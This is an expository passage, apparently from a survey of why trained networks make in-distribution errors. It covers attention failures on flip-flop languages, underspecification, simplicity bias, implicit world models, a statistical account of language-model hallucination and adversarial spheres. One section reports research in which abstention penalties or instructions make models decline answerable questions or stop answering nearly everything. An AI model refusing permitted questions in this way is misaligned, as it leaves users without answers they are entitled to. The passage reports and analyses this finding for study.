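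Attention can also concentrate on the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analysed a single attention layer in which the position value grows steadily along the string. The score that position i gives to position j includes a term c·i·j, where c depends on the learned weights. At the end of a string of length T, this term is cT² for the last position and only cT for the first. If c is slightly above zero, the last position gets the most attention once the string is long enough, even when it holds an ignored bit. If c is slightly below zero, an old write eventually gets more attention than a recent one. Only c = 0 works for every length, and nothing in particular makes training reach exactly zero. Liu and colleagues saw this drift in a one-layer model trained on strings of length 500. On a string of length 834, its attention was right at first but later moved to recent symbols that carried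 no information about the write. That string's length put it outside the support, but the proof suggests how small errors in learned weights can lead to confident wrong choices.

The previous section classed such failures as underspecification and counted them as estimation error, but more data is not the only remedy. The LSTM was trained on less of the same data and always got the rare strings right. Many functions fit the training data, and the architecture influences which one training reaches.

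### Repairs to the flip-flop errors

Liu and colleagues could try many repairs because training one standard model took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. They trained 10,625 transformers in all. Penalising spread-out attention during training reduced errors about tenfold. Strong dropout, which randomly blanks part of the input representation during training, reduced errors on sparse strings by up to a hundredfold. Fixed position encodings helped on dense strings. None of these changes reliably removed the errors on both kinds of string. The attention penalty eliminated dilution, but some models then attended sharply to an early write instead of the latest one.

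More training data from the original distribution and more training steps improved results on sparse strings but made them somewhat worse on dense ones. Results showed no steady trend as networks grew larger. Including sparse and dense strings in training reduced error rates far more than any other change, and in 6 of 25 runs Liu and colleagues found no errors. This requires the developer to know which rare inputs matter, which is easy for a language with three instructions and much harder for prose.

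Scale seemed to help more in models trained on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues translated the task into sentences in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and asked for the state of the light. Larger models, up to one with 20 billion parameters, did better, but all of them became less accurate as the text grew longer. They suspect that similar failures cause some of the errors in which a language model's answer contradicts its own context. They did not test this, and a wrong answer about the light could also come from a misread sentence.

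### Newer architectures

*PaTH Attention* (2025) changes how a transformer handles position. In RoPE, the common method, the effect of position on an attention score depends only on the distance between two tokens. In PaTH, it also depends on the tokens in between. Each of these contributes a matrix I − βww^T, where the vector w and the number β (between 0 and 2) are computed from the input, and the model multiplies the matrices together. When β = 1, the matrix removes the component along w. In principle, a new write can therefore erase the match between a later read and older writes, as the flip-flop task requires.

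The experiments used tiny transformers with one layer and two heads. Two other recent designs, stick-breaking attention and the Forgetting Transformer, were further comparisons.

| Design | Errors on typical strings | Errors on sparse strings | Errors on dense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
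| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

The other designs fail here even on typical strings, unlike the six-layer model of Liu and colleagues, so part of the gap may reflect model size. PaTH's result is still remarkable for a single layer. At 760 million parameters, its advantage on ordinary language tests was smaller, averaging 54.2 against 52.7 for RoPE. When the already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was converted, it gained almost four points on a test of theorem-based questions but lost almost five on a programming test. The matrix products can also become unstable in bfloat16.

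*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) cites earlier theoretical findings that state-space models, a modern family of recurrent networks, can represent the flip-flop language exactly at finite precision. It proposes a harder task with an undo operation, where storing the latest bit is not enough because the model may have to restore an earlier one. *PaTH Attention* notes that some recurrent networks, unlike attention, cannot look up an arbitrary earlier item in a context of unlimited length.

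Other changes to attention don't seem to remove dilution. *SEMA* (2025) finds that differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another to cancel noise, still spreads out as inputs grow. It also cites evidence that linear attention, a substitute for softmax attention that takes less compute, spreads out faster. Developers can use the flip-flop test to check whether a new design helps, and it takes little compute, but success on it is only weak evidence that the design prevents failures with other causes.

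### Written-out reasoning and tools

A language model can write down intermediate results instead of carrying them internally. For the flip-flop task, it could state the current bit after every pair. The next step would depend only on the latest statement and the new pair, which is how a recurrent network solves the task. Liu and colleagues cite earlier successes of this approach on long artificial sequences, but warn that one written step may still contain several memory operations, and an error can occur within it. In the counting experiments of Barbero and colleagues, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 fell quickly with length even with a prompt to break down the problem.

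More recent models still lose track in long written solutions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined failed solutions from 12 models on eight tasks in which each step changes a state. The most common error, at 35%, was a single misplaced element that later steps carried forward. In another 11%, the model returned to states it had already visited, and in 6% it wrote an impossible state. The paper attributes the misplaced elements to diluted attention. That fits the theory, but classifying written mistakes does not measure the attention weights, and the same mistakes could have other causes.

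Its title recommends tools, meaning programs the model can call. A calculator removes arithmetic errors, but the model still has to give it the right numbers, and Barbero and colleagues point out that this requires reliable copying. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tests this directly by having a model compute MD5, a standard recipe that turns a message into a short fingerprint, through a long chain of tool calls. A component called the driver carries four numbers from step to step, while workers do the arithmetic. The exact result of every step is known, so each failure can be traced to its origin.

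The driver caused most failed runs by putting the four numbers in the wrong order or by skipping or repeating a step. Arithmetic errors were rare, and a majority vote among repeated attempts removed almost all of them, but voting on the arithmetic did not reduce the driver's errors. One of these, a jump from step 40 to step 48, recurred in several failed runs, so it was not random. Runs also failed within 12 to 24 steps when the serving software did not return the model's earlier reasoning to it, a cause outside the model's weights.

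Tools therefore help most when they both store the information and do the calculation. If ordinary code stores the four numbers and counts the steps, the model can't miscopy a number or lose count. For MD5, this makes the language model unnecessary. In a task such as following a long contract negotiation, however, someone must first decide what to store, and the model may still misread the text it uses to update that record.

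## Errors that come from the training process

The flip-flop transformers failed to learn a function that their weights could represent, and the design of their attention explained much of the failure. In many other cases, the architecture matters less. Training adjusts a model's parameters to score well on a finite sample by some measure. If several functions fit the sample, training can settle on a wrong one. The measure may also reward something that only resembles what the developer wants. In language models, it can give guessing a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

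### Equal scores, different functions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 20. In the standard model, however, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 58% with the second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

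Large networks can fit the same training data in far more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. The copies were right on 75.9% of the ordinary test images, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points, yet two copies disagreed on 16% of those images on average. At most half of the disagreements between two equally accurate copies can be images that the first got wrong and the second got right. That is 8% of all images, or a third of the first copy's errors. The seed may therefore account for up to a third of a copy's errors, while at least two thirds occur in both copies.

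The spread in the copies' scores grew when the test images changed. It was 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated versions, and a copy's score on the ordinary images did not predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pretraining on a much larger collection of photographs reduced the disagreement on ordinary images to 6.4%, but those models still had a spread of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

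Pixelated photographs are at best borderline in-distribution inputs. A classifier of skin conditions is a better example, because all the photographs used to test it came from the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times with different starting weights, then tested the ten copies separately on each skin type. For one skin type, which made up a fifth of the test set, accuracy varied between the copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). They call this exploratory, and since they tested four skin types, one p-value this low is weak evidence. If the effect is real, though, a developer who looks only at overall accuracy can't tell which copies are less accurate for that skin type.

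Some errors come from a fault in the data rather than from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink does predict the diagnosis in such photographs, so a model that ignored it would score worse on the test set, and training favors using it whatever the random seed. Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two kinds of error apart, but not reliably, because all runs share the biases of the training algorithm, which can produce the same error every time even when the data have no fault.

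### The preference for simple features

Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find simple functions first. Researchers usually count this as an advantage, because simple functions often work well on new inputs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes how it can go wrong with a classifier for white swans and bears. Colour alone gives the right answer for nearly every photograph, but it fails for polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too, but recognising it takes a more complicated function.

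To test this, they built a data set in which the simplicity of each feature is known exactly. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, labelled positive or negative. In 90% of the examples, the first number is between 0.1 and 1 if the example is positive and between −1 and −0.1 if it is negative. In the other 10%, it is between −0.1 and 0.1 and carries no information about the label. The rule "positive if the first number is above zero" is therefore right for 95% of the examples, which is all of the 90% and half of the other 10%.

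Each of the other 49 numbers is enough on its own to determine the class. Its values fall into seven separate bands that alternate between the two classes, so a rule needs six thresholds instead of one. A network that used any one of these numbers correctly would make no errors.

The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. They scored between 94% and 95% on new examples, almost exactly the accuracy possible from the first number alone. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the first number among the test examples, accuracy fell to chance level, 50%. Shuffling the other 49 numbers made no difference. When they removed the first number and trained the same networks on equally many examples, accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. The networks could therefore represent the right function and learn it from a sample of that size, but the easy feature prevented them from learning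 it.

The errors are in-distribution even in the narrow sense, since one example in ten is ambiguous. Training accuracy, at 98% to 99.9%, did not reveal the fault. It was well above the 95% implied by the first number, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous training examples individually.

A developer who follows the retraining tests described earlier could also easily wrongly blame the architecture for these errors, because they persist across training runs. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not remove them. Ensembles, which average several networks, and adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples, left the preference in place on these data sets. Removing the dominant feature from the training data and retraining is the better test, if the developer can identify that feature.

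Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on images that each stacked a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared above a car, and a one always appeared above a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% when it had to learn from the photographs alone. Replacing the photographs at random left the networks' scores practically unchanged, so they would have been just as confident with a zero above a truck.

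Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for simplicity bias comes from semi-synthetic data because nobody has a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can harm some groups even in a balanced data set with no obvious shortcut, because their examples are more complex for the model. Both papers make it more plausible that the bias affects ordinary classifiers. It is much harder to establish how many of an ordinary classifier's errors the bias causes, because nobody can list the features in natural photographs that the model did not learn to use.

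### Correct predictions from a wrong internal model

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Developers often hope the models will also learn how the thing described in the text works. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why good predictions are weak evidence that they have. In its example, two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game would pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

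They also prove that a model has recovered the full rules if the next tokens it allows are always exactly the legal ones. Perfect prediction would therefore be enough, but training always stops short of it, and a model can predict almost perfectly and still be far from recovering the rules.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. On new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route in 97% of cases. The models' proposed next turn was almost always legal. A simple classifier could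 identify the current intersection from the models' internal activations in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination ahead. The same turns are possible after both routes. On a scale where 1 means that the model always treats such routes alike, the three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and connections that would have to pass above other streets. Scattered mistakes alone would not produce such a map, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

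The practical consequence appeared when they forced detours on the models. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
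| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Only some of these failures are in-distribution. A route with a detour is usually not a shortest route, so the first model's training distribution would not produce it. But random walks can contain any series of legal turns, so the third model's failures at 75% fell within the support of its training distribution, though on routes that are unusual there. The invalid routes without detours, between 1% and 4%, came from cases that were both within that support and typical of training.

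The table also complicates the view that next-token prediction is to blame, because all three models had the same objective and the random-walk model was far more robust. It was larger than the shortest-route model and had much more data. But the model trained with altered distances was just as large as the random-walk model and had more than ten times as much text as the shortest-route model, yet did no better than the latter. Variety in the training routes therefore looks like a better explanation than size. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed at once.

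Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in language models of the time, using seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle with three people, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. The test still applies to any task whose rules can be written down exactly.

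In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied planets instead of streets. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned something like Newton's mechanics, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

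The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same program recovered the right law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. In Othello, models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged, because they had learned only as much about the board as the next move requires.

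*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) disputes how much of this is inevitable. A transformer did learn a coherent description, in which planets move on Kepler's ellipses, when it used a smaller vocabulary for the coordinates or output continuous numbers. It learned a Newtonian description only when it was given no more than the last two positions. This makes sense because Newton's laws predict the next position from the current position and velocity, and two positions are enough to work out the velocity. With a longer history, fitting an ellipse also works. The experiment used a simplified version of the original data, with a single time interval between observations, but it suggests that choices such as context length help determine which of several adequate functions training finds.

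The taxi results are more relevant to in-distribution errors than the orbit results, because the orbit model made almost no errors on its own task and its failures came after fine-tuning on another. The orbit results show that a low error rate doesn't reveal the rule behind the predictions. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) changes the training objective so that models predict several tokens ahead, which should make it harder for them to do well by learning only which turns are legal next. It evaluates the models on the shortest taxi routes.

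### Why a model trained on true text still generates falsehoods

Next-token training can also lead language models to produce plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations. In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to introduce a statistical explanation of hallucinations.

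They compare generating statements with the apparently easier task of judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible but false ones, p the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and p̂ the distribution from which the model generates. The judging task mixes two sources in equal parts, statements drawn from p and falsehoods drawn uniformly from E, and asks which are valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task if it accepts a statement x whenever p̂(x) > 1/|E|. Write err for the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err_iiv for the classifier's error rate (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). Then

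err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set A of accepted statements. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of error, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a valid statement. Each accepted falsehood has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the share of falsehoods accepted cannot exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid statements rejected is 1 − p(A), which is at most 1 − p̂(A) + δ. Here 1 − p̂(A) is the probability that the model generates something outside A, which is either a falsehood or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with probability no higher than 1/|E|. The two shares add up to 2 · err_iiv because falsehoods and valid statements each make up half of the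 test, so 2 · err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

To illustrate the bound, suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a person it has no information about, and it gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false answers, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies only the valid half of the examples, and err_iiv = ½. Since A is empty, δ = 0, and the bound gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

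A model that always answers "I don't know", which counts as valid, makes no errors. The inequality still holds, because the model puts all of its probability on a reply that never follows this question in the training text, so δ = 1 and the lower bound is negative. The argument therefore depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text) keeps it small. If δ were not close to zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements by the same factor, up or down, would reduce the training loss, and training would normally make such a simple improvement.

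Kalai and colleagues conclude that we should expect errors from a well-trained base model, one that has had only this first stage of training, but that errors are not inevitable for language models in general. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it would be a poor model of the training text.

### Facts that appear only once

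Given the inequality, we can explain why models hallucinate by asking which facts are hard to classify. Some are hard because the architecture is too weak. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot predict whether "completely out of" continues with "her mind" or "his mind", and it errs at least half the time if the two are equally common. Other facts, such as birthdays, are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its training data.

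For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set has ten birthday statements, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two little-known people. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, and this share of 20% estimates the probability that the next statement from the same source will concern someone who has not appeared at all. The facts seen once matter because they indicate how many are missing. If sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with a probability of at least 99%

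err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question. For birthdays with sr = 20%, a calibrated model and a million examples, this guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples it guarantees 18%. They also describe an algorithm that comes close to sr from above, so for facts of this type the estimate is nearly exact.

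These errors are in-distribution because the questions about unseen people come from the same distribution as the other questions. In the four-part split, they are estimation error, and only text containing the missing facts can remove them.

However, Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answers are random and independent of one another, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real facts are often related. For example, a person's first language is easier to guess once their country is known. An earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, also needed strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier bound is uninformative once the training text is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how regular their probabilities are. The newer bound avoids that problem because its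 correction shrinks as N grows, but it still assumes a simplified world of independent facts.

### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, which could in principle teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being right scores q points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than abstaining however small q is, even for a birthday, where q = 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine use this kind of grading. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but perhaps less than for a passable answer that contains falsehoods.

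Suppose two hypothetical models both answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and are unsure about the other 300. One abstains on all 300, while the other guesses and is right 10% of the time. The guesser ranks higher, with 730 points against 700, although it gave 270 wrong answers and the other model gave none. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the guesser would score 730 − 270 = 460, and the other model would still score 700.

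Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in every question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 95% chance of being right |
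|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Several school and university entrance exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question and to apply it to established benchmarks instead of adding another specialised test. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold one under another, so developers could argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. An evaluator can check whether a model adjusts this way by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the error rates.

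The grading argument has less support than the inequality. It shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading, and the survey shows that such grading is common, but neither measures how much of current models' guessing comes from that grading. To measure that, developers would have to train the same model under both kinds of grading and count the false answers.

Some researchers now use the penalty directly as a training reward, which can leave a model abstaining on almost every question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, a 2026 analysis of such rewards, studies a model that earns +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model answers with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a learned number. If it starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average, training lowers v. But the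 training signal is proportional to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), which falls from 0.25 at v = 0 to about 0.007 at v = −5. By then the model answers fewer than 1% of questions and gets almost no signal to resume answering those it could get right. A second term in the training objective, which normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour, weakens in the same way.

So the model drifts towards answering nothing instead of learning to abstain selectively. According to the analysis, the penalty is correct for an ideal decision-maker, and the problem is how training reaches the decision. This objection does not apply to using the penalty for evaluation, which is what Kalai and colleagues mainly propose. But a drop in false answers is not enough to show that training has succeeded, so a developer also has to check how many answerable questions the model still answers.

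Plain instructions to abstain can have a similar drawback. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that such instructions eliminated GPT-4o's false answers, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it had enough information to answer. The test was small, used an older model and did not change the grading, so it is only indirect evidence about the proposal.

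Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analysis. It sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", which is crude for a long biography that may contain one small mistake or ten serious ones. A question can also be ambiguous in ways that neither the prompt nor the answer reveals. They argue that web search won't solve the problem by itself, because the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

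Confident errors pose a more basic difficulty, because a penalty discourages an answer only if the model's estimate of being right is low. When Mistral-7B-Instruct named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of her book, it gave that answer a probability of 0.99, above every threshold in the table. An instruction to answer only above 90% confidence would not have prevented the error unless further training had first lowered the model's confidence on questions of that kind.

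## Judging whether more data will remove the errors

Of the four parts of the error, only estimation error reliably shrinks when a developer adds training examples from the same distribution. It can shrink slowly, and the model may still make some errors long after it stops making any on the test set. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task for which they could generate unlimited data.

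### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius R = 1.3. The model has to tell which sphere a point is on. The points cover each sphere evenly, so no part of a sphere is rarer than any other, and there is no label noise because the spheres don't touch.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, using each point once. The network then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error. With no errors in 20 million tests, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

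They then searched for errors directly. They moved a random point a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, rescaled it to its original length, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. The rescaling kept the point on its sphere, so the right answer never changed and every error they found was in-distribution. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they could find was on average 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The errors take up so little of the sphere that none of 20 million random points landed on one, yet almost every random point has an error nearby.

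The number of dimensions matters. In two dimensions, the same network made no errors after training on only 100 points. The search also found no errors in networks trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions, although a failed search does not prove that there are none.

### A network whose boundary is known exactly

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could find by algebra. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its output adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the decision depends on

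α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's depend on the learned weights. The network assigns the point to the outer sphere if this number is positive. Its boundary is therefore an ellipsoid, which crosses axis i at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the origin. To separate the spheres, the boundary must cross every axis between 1 and 1.3, so all 500 coefficients must lie between 1/R² ≈ 0.592 and 1. If one coefficient is 1.1, the boundary crosses that axis at 0.95, and the network misclassifies the inner-sphere points around the crossing.

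With 50 million fresh points, training got all 500 coefficients right, so the network had no errors at all. With a training set of one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The paper does not explain the difference.

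A network can have so many wrong coefficients and so few errors because they cancel out. On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates of a point add up to 1 and each averages 1/500, so for a typical point the weighted sum is close to the plain average of the coefficients. Only that average has to lie between 0.592 and 1. Suppose half of the coefficients were 0.5 and the other half 1.1. All 500 would be wrong, but their average would be 0.8, and a standard tail bound shows that the network would misclassify fewer than one random point in 10³⁰. (The normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use would give about 10⁻¹⁸ for the inner sphere, so their estimated error rates are rough.)

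A developer would therefore measure zero test error with both training sets, though only the larger one removed the errors. In other cases no amount of data is enough. When Gilmer and colleagues raised the number of dimensions to 2,000 but kept 1,000 hidden units, the network was half the size it needed to be. At least 1,000 of its coefficients had to be zero, so it misclassified outer-sphere points along those axes. Its estimated error rates were only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, so a test would be just as unlikely to reveal this approximation error.

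Training can create errors. In another run, the quadratic network started with weights that classified every point correctly. It gave inner-sphere points a probability of 0.0016 of being on the outer sphere, and outer-sphere points a probability of 0.9994. Further training lowered the average loss on test points but raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors. The loss falls as the probabilities of right answers rise, even when every answer is already right, so the average loss can fall while some coefficients drift out of range. These errors are optimisation error, as defined earlier.

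### How close the nearest error must be

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the sphere cannot be both common and far away. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and d the average distance from a random inner-sphere point to the nearest misclassified one. For any model, whatever its architecture, d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, and this is the approximation they use in their plots.

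For n = 500, √n is about 22.4. At an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. At one error in a million, Φ⁻¹ is 4.75 and the limit is about 0.21, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only roughly doubles the limit. At one in ten million the limit is 0.23, which is fairly close to the 0.18 measured for the first network.

The proof uses an older geometric result that the errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, like the ice around a pole. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is typically only about 0.045 from zero, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever pole we choose. A cap that covers just 1% of the surface therefore extends to within about 0.10 of the equator.

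Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks to see how close real networks come to this limit. They used three architectures and five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to unlimited data, with four starting points for each combination. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance from ordinary inputs to errors was close to the limit, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. They conclude that high-dimensional geometry is enough to explain why errors lie so close to ordinary inputs, without assuming a flaw in the architecture.

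### The dispute about the cause

The theorem explains where a model's errors lie if it has any, but not why it has them. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that the simple rule of comparing a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 solves the task perfectly. The rule stays correct even if someone moves a point by almost 0.15 in any direction. The geometry therefore does not force a model to make errors.

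*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a near-perfect classifier needs only a modest amount of data if it uses different features. The method links any two points less than about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two random inner-sphere points are about 1.41 apart, two outer-sphere points about 1.84, and one of each about 1.64. The inner-sphere points therefore form one cluster while the outer-sphere points stay isolated, and the method assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it links to the cluster.

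The proof applies in sufficiently many dimensions, with unspecified constants, and Garg and colleagues did not test the classifier on the spheres. It is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees the right answer only after shifts of up to 0.0375, for all but a tiny share of points, while the errors in Gilmer and colleagues' first network were on average 0.18 away along the sphere. The linking rule also has in-distribution errors. An outer-sphere point directly above an inner-sphere training point is only 0.3 away from it, so the rule would link it to that point's cluster and mislabel it. Still, the proof shows that even a small sample can contain enough information for a very low error rate, so the features a model uses affect how much data it needs.

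Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied such points, which lie in the same direction as a training point but on the other sphere. Earlier work had found that a network could do well on random test points and still misclassify all these partner points. This is easiest to explain for a network without biases (added constants), whose score grows in proportion to the length of the input. The sign of the score then depends only on direction, so if the network classifies a training point correctly, it must misclassify the partner point.

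A bias at the output removes this constraint. In experiments with very wide networks on 100-dimensional spheres, accuracy on the partner points jumped from 0% to 50% and then to 100% as the training set grew. A larger output bias had the same effect without extra data, including in an ordinary network 1,000 units wide. Bachmann and colleagues blame the mismatch between this data set, where only length matters, and networks that rely on direction. They did not search the rest of the sphere, so their remedy may not remove the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found.

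Geometry thus explains why errors are so close, while architecture, training and the amount of data determine whether there are any. Geometry explains the distances less well in real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. These errors were much closer than geometry requires, so a developer could move them further away without making them rarer.

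### Rare cases and memorisation

On the spheres, all inputs are equally common, but photographs and text contain many kinds of input that occur only once or twice even in a large sample. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models such data as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example one bird species photographed from one angle. Some subpopulations are so unlike the others that a model cannot predict their label until it has trained on an example from them.

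If a subpopulation appears exactly once among n training examples, its true frequency may be around 1/n, in which case remembering the label will help with future inputs. It may also be far rarer, and then the label is almost useless. A single example does not reveal which is the case, so the model has to memorise both kinds to get the lowest error. Feldman proves that, when the labels are correct,

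expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

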